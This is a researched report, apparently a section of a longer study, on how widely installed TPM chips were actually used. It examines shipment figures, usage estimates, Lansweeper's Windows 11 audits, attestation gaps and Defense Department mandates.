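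Challener was co-chair of the TCG's TPM Working Group when he wrote this, so few people knew the history better. But he was also presenting the successor to a chip that had disappointed, and it was easier to blame an obstacle that outsiders had demanded than a weakness in the product. Osborn and Challener give no measurements to support the ranking. Their article also lists other obstacles, including ambiguities in the specification and rigid rules for using keys.

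The industry had also described the obstacle differently. Help Net Security's promotional article, from about 2010, calls turning on the chip "a trivial technical challenge" for a company with an IT department. Both descriptions can be right about different buyers. Shipping the chips switched off was probably decisive for home users and for developers who wanted a mass market, but it explains less about large companies that knew what they had bought.

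Version 2.0 turned the chip on by default, and its separate hierarchies ended the competition to be the chip's single owner. Microsoft then required firmware to leave the chip available to Windows, and announced that every system submitted for Windows certification after 1 January 2015 would need a TPM 2.0. The rule applied only to new submissions, so a PC that had already passed could remain on sale without one.

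That arrangement was close to what the NSA had asked for, but it contradicted the German white paper because the chip arrived switched on and the manufacturer's firmware had authority over part of it without the buyer's consent. The German government could only call on manufacturers to follow its principles, whereas Microsoft could refuse to certify their PCs. The Trusted Computing Group's *Condemning and Defeating Surveillance Through Open Security Standards* (2015) still described the group's own principles as the guide to all its activities.

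The NSA's advice became simpler. Its *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) recommends buying devices with version 2.0 or later, and the summary contains little about persuading anyone to turn the chip on.

### What the critics gained

Because the TPM was opt-in, no publisher could assume that its customers had a working chip for about a decade, from the first TPM laptops in 2002 to the arrival of version 2.0. Anderson's warning about 2008 did not come true. In May of that year Nolan Bushnell, the founder of Atari, still predicted that the TPM would end piracy of computer games. Schneier (2008), in *TPM to End Piracy*, laughed at him and wrote that the chip "may someday" enforce the security of media companies against users. Three years later Wilson found that most enterprises had not turned it on.

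It is hard to say how much of this the default achieved. Publishers would have struggled to check reports from millions of differently configured PCs even if every chip had been running. Anderson had also listed several kinds of lock-in that needed no TPM, so shipping business PCs with the chip switched off did not prevent them. By 2003, printers rejected rival ink cartridges, phones checked for genuine batteries, and Sony's PlayStation 2 checked its memory cartridges, each using its own authentication chip.

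Some of what the critics described did happen on TPM machines early on. In Dark Reading's *Yes, Trusted Computing Is Used For DRM*, written before Windows Vista was finished, a reporter tries to open a restricted PDF on a Lenovo laptop. The software asks for a fingerprint, rejects the reporter's and accepts a Lenovo employee's. Anderson had predicted that companies would restrict documents this way. But the demonstration showed a company guarding its own files, and the reporter agreed this would be useful if someone stole the laptop.

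Uses closer to the original fears came later. A 2022 copy of Wikipedia's article *Trusted Platform Module* lists DRM, the enforcement of software licences and the prevention of cheating in online games among the chip's uses. This is weak evidence, because the list does not show how common any of these uses are. Still, preventing cheating in games was Schoen's example of a purpose that players would welcome but that would shut out unapproved software. Nothing on the list resembles Anderson's example of a law firm trapped by its clients' documents.

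The critics did not get a change to the chip that would outlast the switched-off default. Once TPMs came switched on, owners who feared lock-out had to rely on the TCG's principles, which depended on companies judging their own conduct. Windows 11 now requires a TPM 2.0. Microsoft's stated reason is protection against firmware attacks and ransomware, but Schoen had found nothing in the draft principles for deciding whether a reason like that is good enough.

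## How many installed TPMs were in use

Most TPMs came switched off, so far fewer were in use than were installed. The difference is hard to quantify because the industry counted the chips it shipped, but nobody counted the chips that software used. People who estimated that number were often referring to different stages of deployment.

### Chips shipped

The earliest of the round totals, 100 million, appears in the Trusted Computing Group's white paper *Enterprise Security* and SC Media's article *Crypto chip how the TPM bolsters enterprise security*, both from about 2008. Larger totals followed every year or so. In *Changing the status quo for security*, Brian Berger of Wave Systems, which sold software for managing TPMs, wrote that over 300 million computers had one. The NSA put the figure at over 400 million in *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*. Wave's chief scientist,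 Robert Thibadeau, said at the NSA's conference in September 2011 that it was more than 500 million, according to eWeek's *Trusted Computing Fortifies Cyber-Defenses* (2011). The TCG claimed more than 600 million PCs in Computer Weekly's *2012* (2012).

| Date | Total shipped | Who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 2008 | Over 100 million | The TCG |
| About 2010 | Over 300 million | Berger, of Wave Systems and the TCG's board |
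| 2011, probably before September | Over 400 million | The NSA |
| September 2011 | Over 500 million | Thibadeau, of Wave Systems |
| 2012 | Over 600 million | The TCG |

The TCG and one of its member companies supplied every figure here except the NSA's, and the NSA gave no source for its own.

In March 2015 the TCG still gave a total of "more than 500 million PCs" on its web page *Authentication*, although it had claimed 600 million three years earlier. The date on a page therefore doesn't reliably show when someone last updated its numbers.

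The totals are good enough to give an order of magnitude, and they show that forecasts of how many TPMs would be installed were fairly accurate. Prince (2007), in *Future of TPM Technology Discussed at RSA Conference*, reports that the analyst Roger Kay predicted 250 million TPMs on client systems by 2010. Prince's sentence is garbled and could refer to one year's shipments, but if it means a running total, the prediction was, if anything, too low. Kay was answering critics who said that users had no interest in the chip, and part of his audience remained sceptical.

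Total shipments are larger than the installed base because companies scrap old PCs. If companies had scrapped all of the first 100 million machines by 2012, about 500 million of the 600 million shipped would have remained in service. If the number of chips in use was 1% of shipments, for example, it would then have been 1.2% of the installed base. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about how many chips were in use.

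By late 2012 or early 2013 the TCG was using a broader count. Radcliff reports in *Delayed reaction* that it claimed more than a billion devices had a TPM, a self-encrypting drive or both. The TCG also standardises self-encrypting drives, which are disks with their own encryption hardware. The count included servers, network equipment and embedded systems, so it is not comparable with the earlier figures for PCs.

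### Estimates of use from 2008 to 2013

The estimates of use are vaguer than the shipment counts. Most are estimates of how many companies use TPMs, and a company can count as a user whether it has turned on 50 chips or 50,000.

| Date | Who made the estimate | What they said | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2008 | Aberdeen Group, a research firm | Few enterprises had activated the chip | Switched on |
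| About 2010 | Berger, crediting Aberdeen | "Only a small fraction" of users had activated it | Switched on |
| Probably 2011 | Stephen Sprague, head of Wave Systems | No more than 1 to 2 percent of chips were in use | Used |
| September 2011 | Wilson, a trade journalist | Most enterprises had not turned it on; only a few relied on it to authenticate users or secure data | Switched on, then used |
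| Late 2012 or early 2013 | Neil Kittleson of the NSA | A "miniscule amount of devices" on the defence network used it | Used |

Of these, the Aberdeen study came closest to being a survey. The Trusted Computing Blog, summarising it in March 2008, reported that almost all enterprise-class PCs had the hardware but few enterprises had activated it. SC Media reported from the same study that, among organisations using the TPM, four in five relied on it for PC login, user authentication and securing the startup sequence, almost as many used it to authenticate a PC joining the network, and two-thirds used it to protect full-disk encryption.

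Those are shares of the organisations that already used the chip. The TCG reprinted the results in *Enterprise Security* under the label "Survey of current TPM users". Suppose Aberdeen had questioned 200 companies and found ten users, eight of which relied on the TPM for login. The result would be "four out of five", even though 95% of the companies had idle chips. SC Media, the TCG and the blog all omit the number of organisations in the sample, and without it the percentages cannot be converted into a number of chips.

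The network result also looks high. In 2011 Fisher and colleagues thought that measuring a computer's software from startup onward was not ready to deploy, so it would be surprising if nearly four in five TPM users had been checking such measurements three years earlier. Those users were probably checking which machine was connecting, which is much easier.

Derek Brink of Aberdeen said the study's most compelling finding was that companies that had activated their trusted computing infrastructure were better at security governance, risk management and compliance. The chip may not have caused any of this, because a company with a careful IT department is more likely to find the TPM.

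Berger's "small fraction" may come from the same Aberdeen study. He cited it alongside a count of 300 million computers, but in 2008 the industry was claiming only 100 million. Either Aberdeen studied the question again later, or he combined an old finding with a newer total. Either way, it is not safe to treat his statement as a second measurement.

The TCG agreed that use was low, which carries some weight because it had an interest in claiming success. In *How to Use the TPM*, written shortly before the ISO standard came out in 2009, the TCG called it strange that many organisations had not taken advantage of a chip in virtually every enterprise computer sold.

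Kittleson's remark is the most telling of the five. He managed the NSA's trusted computing work and so advocated the technology, but he had no TPM software to sell and was describing a network his agency supported. He told Radcliff that only a tiny number of devices on that network used the chip, more than five years after the Department of Defense began requiring it in new computers. That was long enough to replace most of the department's PCs, so the requirement had put the chip in the machines but done very little to get it used.

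### Where the 1 to 2 percent came from

The best-known figure comes from Sprague, who told Dark Reading that the industry consensus was that "no more than 1 to 2 percent" of TPM chips were in use. The reporter wrote that by some estimates 99 percent of the chips were turned off.

The circulating copies of the article are undated, but it probably dates from the first half of 2011. It places Christopher Tarnovsky's successful attack on an Infineon TPM in the previous year, and Tarnovsky announced that attack in February 2010. The article could be from late 2010 if the reporter used "last year" loosely. It also describes the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as having recently started a rollout to 30,000 of its 150,000 users. Berger gave a figure of more than 35,000 for the same project at about the same time, and by September 2011 the figure was 85,000.

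It reports that the TCG estimated shipments at "well more than 300", with the word "million" evidently missing. On that base the arithmetic is simple:

300 million × 1% = 3 million chips
300 million × 2% = 6 million chips

The same percentages would give 5 to 10 million if applied to the 500 million that Thibadeau claimed that September. Both ranges are estimates. According to the same article, there was no real way to count how many TPMs were turned on, and Sprague attributed his figure to a consensus without describing how anyone had reached it.

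Sprague also had a commercial interest in the subject. Wave's basic software came with Dell's business PCs, according to SC Media, and a company that wanted to manage the chips centrally had to buy the server software. A tiny usage figure implied a large market of customers who had already paid for the hardware, and Sprague's sales pitch was that turning on the TPMs would do more for a typical company's security than any other investment it could make in the next year. But a tiny figure was also awkward for a company whose products depended on the chip, so his incentive does not clearly push the number in one direction.

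Sprague's position as a seller of TPM software is a better reason to think the figure is too low. He said that on nine out of ten company visits, Wave had to tell managers that they owned TPMs. A seller of TPM software mostly visits companies that have not started using the chip, and sees less of those that turned on BitLocker on their own, using Microsoft's instructions. BitLocker was the chip's most widespread use, according to Dark Reading's *A Tipping Point For The Trusted Platform Module?*, from about 2008.

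It is also unclear whether the number describes chips in use or chips switched on. Sprague spoke of chips "being used", while the reporter wrote of chips turned off. A TPM that a laptop's owner switched on but never used fits neither description. If there were many of these, 2% of TPMs could have been in use while 5% or 10% were switched on.

Sprague's figure of 1 or 2 percent did not come from a sample of PCs. At most, it supports the conclusion that a low single-digit percentage of installed TPMs were probably in use around 2011. Nothing published at the time contradicts that, and Wilson, Brink and Kittleson all describe use as rare.

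### The named deployments

Another way to estimate the number is to add up the chips at companies known to have used them. Wilson names two large ones, both on Sprague's word. PwC had an 85,000-seat implementation, and BASF, the German chemical company, had about 80,000 devices.

85,000 + 80,000 = 165,000
165,000 ÷ 500,000,000 = 0.033%

Even the low end of Sprague's range, 1% of 500 million, is 5 million chips, about thirty times as many. Reaching it would have taken nearly sixty deployments as large as PwC's.

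Earlier case studies add little to the count. The TCG's *Enterprise Security* describes a Japanese drug maker with more than 20,000 seats, a technology manufacturer with more than 2,000 field staff, a law firm with hundreds of personnel and the Papa Gino's pizza chain. Even with the drug maker and the manufacturer included, the share is below 0.04%. Kay had already told his audience in 2007 about a pharmaceutical company with Lenovo's software and a pizzeria chain, apparently the same two customers. If the industry was repeating its success stories a year or more later, it probably had few.

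Still, the sum is a minimum, because nobody was trying to list every deployment and companies rarely publicise how they protect their laptops. The NSA used the chip on its own laptops but didn't say how many. Berger named Boeing, BAE Systems, General Dynamics and Rockwell Collins as companies embracing the technology, also without numbers. Smaller firms and individuals who turned on BitLocker would never have appeared in a trade article.

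Parts of the lower bound are also uncertain. Wilson writes that BASF used the TPM "to provide self-encryption", but in a self-encrypting drive, the drive does the encrypting. A company can have such drives without using its TPMs. Radcliff reports that before Barnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, turned its attention to TPMs, virtually all of the 1,280 laptops it had issued had self-encrypting drives. BASF may have used the two together, but the 80,000 could also be a count of drives.

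The evidence for PwC is better because the firm described its own project. Gautam Muralidharan, a manager in its security advisory services, told the NSA's conference that the work began in 2009 and that 95 percent of the firm's laptops already contained a TPM. PwC expected to use the chip to authenticate up to 80 percent of its users by the end of its fiscal year. According to Sprague, these users typed a PIN into the laptop, and a key in the TPM replaced a password when they connected to the company's network. The network therefore had to check the key, so the project reached the fifth stage for the machine's identity, though not for its software.

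PwC is a rare case in which the gap between installed and used TPMs can be estimated within one organisation. The chip was in 95% of laptops. If 85,000 of 150,000 users had moved to it by the autumn of 2011, 57% were using it. That left a gap of about 38 points, roughly two years after PwC, a committed company, began to close it. The estimate is rough because one figure counts users and the other counts laptops, and some of the 85,000 moves may have been planned but not yet made.

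### Lansweeper's audits

Much more data became available in 2021, when Microsoft made TPM 2.0 a requirement for Windows 11. Lansweeper, a Belgian company whose software inventories the devices on its customers' networks, checked about 30 million Windows devices in 60,000 organisations against the new requirements. It repeated the check in 2022, and in 2023 with an estimated 33 million devices.

| Audit | Passed the TPM test | Failed | Not compatible or not enabled | Supported processor |
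| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 52.55% | 19.26% | 28.19% | 44.4% |
| 2022 | 64.57% | 14.66% | 20.77% | 57.26% |
| 2023 | 74.80% | Just under 9% | 16.44% | 67.57% |

Press reports disagreed about the two middle columns. For 2021, Neowin's *Huge survey of professional PCs shows majority just aren't ready* gives a failure rate of 19.26%, whereas HotHardware's *New Survey Confirms Over Half Of Business PCs Can't Install Windows 11* gives just over 29%, with 19% incompatible or not enabled. BornCity's *Lansweeper Windows 11 Readyness-Test* (2022) also swaps the two shares for 2022.

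Lansweeper's own account shows which percentage belongs to which group. In *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?*, Dochy (2023) writes that just under 9% failed and that 16.44% "were not TPM compatible or did not have it enabled". Hypertext quotes Lansweeper describing the 2022 figures in the same way, and the second group is again larger. London Loves Tech's *43 per cent of Microsoft devices still can't run Windows 11* reports that failures fell by 4.6 points from the earlier year and the other group by 7.4 points. These changes fit only if the earlier shares were 19.26% for failures and 28.19% for the other group.

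The audit checks for TPM version 2.0, according to Lansweeper's *Windows 11 requirements audit cloud*, so a workstation that failed most likely had an older version, although Dochy does not say so. The other group combines machines that have no TPM with machines whose TPM is off, so the audit can't show how many installed chips were off. In 2021, the share of workstations with an idle chip could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 28%.

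On this reading, about 72% of workstations in 2021 had a TPM of some version that Windows could detect, counting both those that passed Lansweeper's test and those that failed. The test measured whether the chip was switched on, and a workstation could pass without any program having stored a key in the TPM. Comparing this figure with Sprague's 1 to 2% therefore does not show that use rose more than thirtyfold in a decade.

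A far smaller share of virtual machines had a TPM enabled. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a physical one, so it has no chip of its own. It has a TPM only if an administrator gives it a virtual one or passes through the host's. In 2021 only 0.23% of virtual workstations had TPM 2.0 enabled, and in 2022 the share was 1.33%. Dochy explained that Windows had never required a TPM and that administrators rarely configured one for virtual machines. These machines do not belong in a count of installed but idle chips, because they have no chip to turn on. The figure still matters because a company whose staff work on virtual desktops can have a TPM in every laptop and none in the systems where the work happens.

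It is unclear how well the sample represents business PCs. Tittel points out in *Business PC Survey Sez Under Half Are Windows 11 Ready* that Lansweeper disclosed little about the kinds of organisations it covered. Techzine's *Only 2.6 percent of all Windows devices run on Windows 11* notes that more than 10 percent of the supposed PCs in 2022 ran Windows Server, and that Lansweeper did not define "workstation". The machines presumably belong to organisations that use inventory software, which may manage their PCs better than others do. Even so, a scan of tens of millions of devices is far better evidence than a consensus recalled in an interview.

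### Switching on old machines, or buying new ones

The share of workstations that passed the TPM test rose by 22 points in the two years after Microsoft released Windows 11. Most of the increase doesn't seem to have come from owners turning on unused chips to meet the Windows 11 requirement.

About 10.5 of the 22 points came from the shrinking share of machines that failed the test, and this part cannot be the result of anyone changing a setting. If those machines had an older TPM, it was already on. The other 11.75 points came from the mixed group of machines with no chip or a disabled one, so switching on TPMs could have contributed roughly that much at most.

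The processor results suggest that the true contribution was much smaller. Changing a firmware setting cannot give a PC a supported processor, so apart from small changes to Microsoft's list, the share of workstations with one rises only when companies replace PCs.

| Change | TPM test passed | Supported processor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 to 2022 | +12.0 points | +12.9 points |
| 2022 to 2023 | +10.2 points | +10.3 points |

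If IT departments had been turning on large numbers of TPMs in old machines, the first column should be well ahead of the second, but it is slightly behind. However, in 2021 the TPM share was already about 8 points above the processor share, so at least some PCs had a working TPM 2.0 and a processor that Microsoft did not support. Replacing one of these PCs raises the processor share but not the TPM share, so replacement should raise the TPM share a little less than the processor share. A few points of the TPM gain could therefore still have come from turning on TPMs in old machines. Dochy attributed the increase in both shares to companies steadily replacing old devices.

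Much of the change also came before Windows 11. Neowin reported the 2021 results before Microsoft released Windows 11 to the public, and more than half of the workstations already met the TPM requirement. TPM 2.0 came switched on by default, and Microsoft's certification rules had pushed PC makers to include it for years. By 2023, 74.80% of workstations met the TPM requirement, but only 8.35% of devices ran Windows 11.

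Windows 11 adoption later began to catch up with the hardware, rising from 23.1% of business devices in September 2024 to 60.1% in September 2025, according to *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2024; Dochy, 2025). Dochy left out the TPM test results in both years, so the figures for the chip itself end in 2023. He attributed the rise to new hardware, Microsoft's upgrade campaigns and the approaching end of support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025.

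That surge could have happened without anyone switching on a TPM in a business PC. In 2023, about 68% of workstations already met all the main requirements for the automatic upgrade, more than the 60.1% that were running Windows 11 in 2025. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, with 33 million devices in 2023 and just over 8 million in 2025. The 60.1% also only approximates the share of workstations with active TPMs, because Microsoft let users manually install Windows 11 on hardware that did not meet its requirements.

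### Firmware updates and games

Home-built and enthusiast desktops are the most likely place to find TPMs that came into use because of Windows 11. Many Intel and AMD processors from before 2021 could run a TPM 2.0 in firmware, without a separate chip, but motherboards sold on their own often came with the function disabled. After Microsoft announced in June 2021 that Windows 11 would require a TPM 2.0, ASUS, Gigabyte, MSI and other motherboard makers released firmware updates that turned it on by default.

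An update of this kind changed the default on a machine somebody already owned, a choice the opt-in policy had left to the user. Owners no longer had to find the right menu, but they still had to install new firmware, which many home users never do. In 2025 Intel still told businesses, in *What Is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?*, that TPM 2.0 "is built into most newer PCs but must be activated".

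Online games gave home users a more immediate reason to turn on their TPMs. In 2021 Riot Games began to require TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, a firmware check on startup software, for players of its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11. Activision required both for the PC version of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* in 2025. In September 2025 the Trusted Computing Group published a post on how a TPM can strengthen measures against cheating. A player with a suitable PC who sees an error message instead of the game has a strong incentive to open the firmware menu that night, and doesn't need an IT department's approval. In 2011, when perhaps one chip in fifty was in use, the same requirement would have left a publisher with almost no players.

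A game's TPM requirement alone does not show whether the chip is used or only switched on. The game can check through Windows that a TPM 2.0 is present, without using the chip. Or the publisher's servers can require a signed report and reject players whose report is wrong, which would take a home PC to the last of the five stages. Either way, Lansweeper's figures would miss nearly all of these machines, because its TPM results come from organisations' networks. The chips that owners switched on in existing PCs after 2021 are therefore probably concentrated in the part of the market that the audits cover least.

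## Why a chip that was switched on could still go unused

A player who switches on a TPM to get into a game has no more work to do, because the publisher has already written the software that checks for the chip. A company that switched on its laptops' TPMs in 2005 had no such ready-made software. Windows had no built-in support for the chip, and a program could reach it only through a driver from the chip's manufacturer.

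### Software that could talk to the chip

Suciu and Carean (2010), in *Benchmarking the True Random Number Generator of TPM Chips*, blamed the poor reception of version 1.1 partly on this lack of support and partly on incompatible drivers. Even to get a random number from the TPM, a programmer had to know which company made it. Sinosun's software library let a program call the TCG's standard functions directly, whereas Infineon's required the company's own development kit. The library files also had different names. A program meant for every business PC therefore needed separate code for each brand of TPM.

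Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, included a component that passes commands to a TPM of any brand. That was nearly five years after the ThinkPad T30, and companies that stayed on Windows XP did not get the component. It did little more than deliver commands, so programmers still had to assemble each one, byte by byte, from the TCG's specification.

Suciu and Carean tested chips from four manufacturers. The specification lets a program request up to 2,048 random bytes at once, but only the Sinosun chip returned that many. The Atmel chip stopped at 768 without reporting an error, so a careless program could have mistaken leftover data for random numbers. The fastest chip was almost thirty times as fast as the slowest. A software company could discover such differences only by testing the chips itself.

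Companies could also buy ready-made tools. In its guide from about 2009, the Trusted Computing Group listed products from Phoenix, NTRU, Wave Systems and Infineon. The group named added cost and complexity as two of the most common reasons for not using the TPM, and responded that the chip itself cost little or nothing extra. That response did not address the cost of management software for companies that needed it.

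BitLocker came with only some editions of Vista. Ali (2007) complained in *New DoD encryption mandate*, an August mailing-list discussion, that Microsoft offered it only in the expensive Ultimate edition and in a business edition that required a separate contract. Ali also complained that BitLocker had no central management.

### Keys that a company could lose

Central management mattered because a TPM ties keys to one machine and, if software seals them, to one set of startup measurements. This stops thieves, but an ordinary problem can also lock out the owner.

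| What happens | Effect on a sealed disk key | What the company must have ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee forgets the startup PIN | The TPM withholds the key | A stored recovery key that the help desk can find |
| The motherboard fails | The only chip that can open the key is gone | A recovery key or a backup of the disk key |
| A firmware update changes the measurements | The registers no longer match | A recovery key, or a procedure that reseals the disk key |
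| Someone clears the chip because nobody knows the owner password | The chip can no longer open anything it encrypted | Backups of every key that matters |

Balfe, Gallery and colleagues (2008), in *Challenges for Trusted Computing*, warned that frequent patching would make the third case routine. Each time a measured component is updated, the company has to unseal the data and seal it again, and it loses access if it forgets. If this step failed on 1% of 10,000 laptops, 100 employees would see a recovery screen the next morning. Disk encryption that ignores the startup measurements does not fail in this way, so the feature that makes the TPM better also creates this risk.

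Around the same time, Dark Reading called key management the chip's weak spot and reported that its complexity limited how many organisations used the chip. Ali made the same point about failed motherboards, and wrote that one large, unnamed company had decided to ignore the TPM.

TPM 2.0 can avoid the patching problem. Software can seal a secret to a signing key instead of to particular register values, and the chip then releases the secret when the registers match any values the key's holder has signed. When an update changes the measurements, the security team signs the new ones. Someone still has to run that process and protect the signing key.

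### What attestation needs beyond the chip

The owner of a TPM can create storage keys on demand, and no outside company has to certify them, according to tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods* (2019), a guide from an open-source project. Attestation is harder because the verifier has to trust a chip in somebody else's machine. It needs four things that the chip cannot provide:

1. A certificate from the chip's maker, showing that the endorsement key belongs to a genuine TPM.
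2. An authority that vouches for the key that signs the reports.
3. A list of known-good measurements.
4. A verifier with a reason to refuse a machine, and a means of doing it.

**The maker's certificate.** The endorsement certificate is the first in a chain, and Balfe and colleagues described two others. The PC maker certifies that it built the TPM into the machine correctly, and a testing laboratory certifies that the design meets the specification. An owner whose chip arrived without an endorsement certificate could create one, but outside authorities might not recognise it. In 2024 the NSA wrote that some manufacturers supply the PC maker's certificate with certain business PCs and servers, sometimes only if the buyer requests it when ordering.

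In 2008, Balfe and colleagues described the certificate system for trusted computing as "largely unavailable and unspecified". Liability was one obstacle, because an authority that vouched for a signing key would rely on certificates from the chip maker, the PC maker and the laboratory, and the researchers knew of nobody who had published the terms for relying on those certificates. If an endorsement key leaked, several independent organisations would have to cancel every certificate that depended on it.

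The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) published a protocol for certifying identity keys in 2014, eleven years after version 1.2. In January 2015 it added one for the endorsement key and the PC maker's certificate, and admitted that provisioning the chip "historically posed some challenges" (Trusted Computing Group 2015). By 2019, tpm2-software's guide described PC makers creating and certifying signing keys before delivery. But the NSA wrote in 2024 that TPMs did not ship with an identity key and that administrators should create one when they deploy a machine. A company can act as its own authority and certify the keys on its own laptops, but a bank that wants reports from its customers' PCs still needs an authority that both sides trust.

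The gap that has lasted longest is the lack of a public database of known-good measurements. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a blog post by an engineer who has deployed these systems, no such database existed in April 2026 or had ever existed. The post gives the example of one computer model with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three versions of the files that load with the kernel, which makes 72 possible combinations.

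3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations

Five hardware models bring the total to 360. The true number is higher because a register's final value depends on the order of the measurements, and identical machines can load their drivers in different orders. Outsiders also cannot reconstruct some measurements, because Intel discloses some of its methods only under a confidentiality agreement and Dell records configuration data in an undocumented format.

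Researchers had proposed handing the problem to a specialist, who would certify that a configuration had some desirable property, such as having no known flaws. Balfe and colleagues objected that the specialist would need the same list and might have to repeat an expensive evaluation after every patch, but they saw an advantage in having fewer, better-equipped organisations do the work.

The TCG published a format for lists of good measurements, the Reference Integrity Manifest, in 2020. Manufacturers are not required to use it, and most do not. The NSA found in 2024 that few hardware and software vendors supplied such records, so the engineer's complaint in the blog applies more widely.

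Secure Boot, the firmware check on startup software, avoided this problem because its lists contain mostly signing keys, so a new version of a bootloader passes if the same trusted key has signed it. Microsoft and other vendors maintain the lists. The NSA described the data as widely available and rapidly updated, and found no equivalent for the TPM.

Organisations that use attestation have therefore stopped comparing whole register values. Their verifiers replay the log of startup events, confirm that it matches the signed registers, and apply a rule to each event, such as whether the firmware version is on an approved list. A firmware update then changes one entry in the log. However, the descriptions in the log are not part of the hash, so an attacker can alter them without changing the signed value. Each organisation also has to build its own approved list by measuring machines that it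 believes are clean.

Using the chip to control access requires a verifier that can refuse a machine. The NSA had a working demonstration of one by about 2012. Radcliff reports that an infected device tried to connect, failed attestation and was turned away, and that the server alerted an administrator. In November 2024 the NSA still knew of no commercial system that combined identity keys, signed reports and known-good data to decide which machines to admit. Its own open-source program, HIRS, could report changes to a machine but could not decide whether to admit it.

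When a verifier can refuse machines, even a low error rate can stop many people from working. If an organisation checks 100,000 computers every morning and wrongly rejects one in a thousand, 100 people cannot work. The NSA gave a similar reason for not making more uses compulsory: some might "unacceptably impact device availability" for certain missions.

Cloud companies have come closest to routine checking. Microsoft, Google and Intel run attestation services that evaluate the event log, and a customer of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves can require an exact match because each software image produces one predictable measurement. Ordinary laptop fleets lack that predictability. According to Unmitigated Risk, a simple, reliable service for checking any TPM's report did not exist at scale in April 2026.

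### The Defense Department

The US Department of Defense's experience suggests that even a determined buyer would have struggled to overcome these gaps. The department had money, the NSA's advice and authority over its own offices.

The Army moved first, buying Dell and Gateway laptops with TPM 1.2 in March 2006. By July it was preparing to require the chip in all its new computers. In Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006), Ed Velez, a technology chief in the Army's procurement programme, said that the Army was "pre-positioned with the hardware" but had not finished connecting the chip to its software.

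A year later, the whole Department of Defense followed. *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007), a memorandum of 3 July from its chief information officer, required a TPM in new computers wherever the technology was available. An office that bought a machine without one had to justify it in writing. His stated reasons were "anticipation of emerging encryption product capabilities" and future requirements for identifying devices.

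The memorandum's main order, to encrypt sensitive data on laptops and removable media, could have put the chip to use. The Department of Defense required the chip, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) told offices not to use BitLocker, the best-known program that used it, for this encryption. BitLocker had not yet passed validation under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic products, and the department had just arranged contracts for nine other encryption products. The document mentions deadlines for encrypting 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, but none for using TPMs.

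In March 2014 the Department of Defense replaced the memorandum with a formal instruction, *Cybersecurity* (2014). It kept the justification of "anticipation" and added a requirement that vendors deliver the TPM "turned on and ready for provisioning" rather than switched off by default. It also made the NSA's director responsible for identifying uses for the chip and planning how to introduce them.

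The NSA published its list of uses ten years and eight months later. NSA analyst Zachary Blum said in the press release that the report defined uses that "have long been undefined".

| Status in November 2024 | Uses of the TPM |
| --- | --- |
| Required by the department's configuration rules | Protecting login credentials on centrally managed machines; protecting stored data, though other methods are allowed |
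| Recommended | Identifying devices; comparing a delivered machine with the manufacturer's record of it; watching for changes in startup measurements |
| Dependent on future features | Auditing the software supply chain; checking machines continuously before granting access; setting up new machines automatically |

The NSA expected more of these uses to become requirements as the missing pieces arrived. Meanwhile, an office that had bought TPMs but had no use for them could ask whether it had satisfied the 2014 instruction. The NSA said the department "only requires organizations to purchase devices that include TPMs", where its configuration rules call for them. Those rules require some machines to use the chip, so the department had gone further than buying hardware. But every use that depends on a verifier judging a computer's software was still optional or in the future.

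Buying the chips early was defensible because it kept open the option of using them later. Each cost about a dollar, nobody planned to add them to old machines, and the department could not know when useful software would arrive. But so few devices on the defence network were using the chip by about 2012 that most of the first machines probably never used it.

### Testing the rival explanations

TPM 2.0 and Windows 8 began to change the default in the early 2010s, so an explanation for the idle chips can be tested against what happened as new PCs replaced old ones.

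| Explanation | What should have followed |
| --- | --- |
| The chips shipped switched off | Use should rise for every purpose, including attestation |
| Buyers did not know they had them | Informed buyers should use the chip, and others should leave it idle |
| The model did not suit employee-chosen devices | Employers that issue their own PCs should adopt it, and few others should demand it |
| Alternatives were cheaper | The chip should stay idle wherever something else does the same job |
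| Products did not work together | Uses under one supplier's control should spread, and uses that need several suppliers should stall |

Kittleson, the NSA's programme manager, told Radcliff that Windows 8 should speed adoption on the defence networks, and this prediction about the default was half right. By 2023 most of the business workstations in Lansweeper's audit had a working TPM 2.0, and by 2024 the Defense Department required the chip for credentials. Attestation of a machine's software did not follow, even where the department had ordered vendors to turn the chips on. The opt-in policy explains why so many chips stopped at the first stage, but not why verifiers were still so rare a decade after that policy ended.

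Sprague of Wave Systems blamed ignorance, and the industry repeated his explanation long after he gave it. In a press release from the Trusted Computing Group (2020), Steve Hanna of its technical committee said that users' lack of knowledge was "the only thing stopping" them from using hardware security they already had, but he offered no figures. The Defense Department had known about the chip since at least 2006 and still made little use of it, so knowledge was not enough. Owners' knowledge also matters less now that Windows can provision a TPM without their help. Ignorance is still a fair explanation when people don't use features that Windows leaves to them, such as a startup PIN.

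John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought trusted computing was out of date because employees around 2011 were increasingly choosing their own devices and applications. He wrote that a technology focused on locking users down was "aiming way, way behind the duck", Dark Reading reported. His argument is stronger for phones and tablets than for PCs. The Defense Department buys its own computers, yet it had trouble with the same stage as everyone else, and some game publishers now require a TPM on PCs that players chose for themselves. Roger Kay, the analyst who had forecast TPM shipments, told Radcliff that Apple, Google and Microsoft used different standards, not all of which supported the TPM. A company therefore could not check every device its staff used with TPMs alone.

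Adrian Lane of the research firm Securosis preferred virtual desktops, which a company can patch and manage centrally, to security hardware that was inflexible and aged quickly. Some chips sat idle because organizations used a substitute, as Barnabas Health did with self-encrypting drives. The NSA accepts such drives in place of TPM-based disk encryption.

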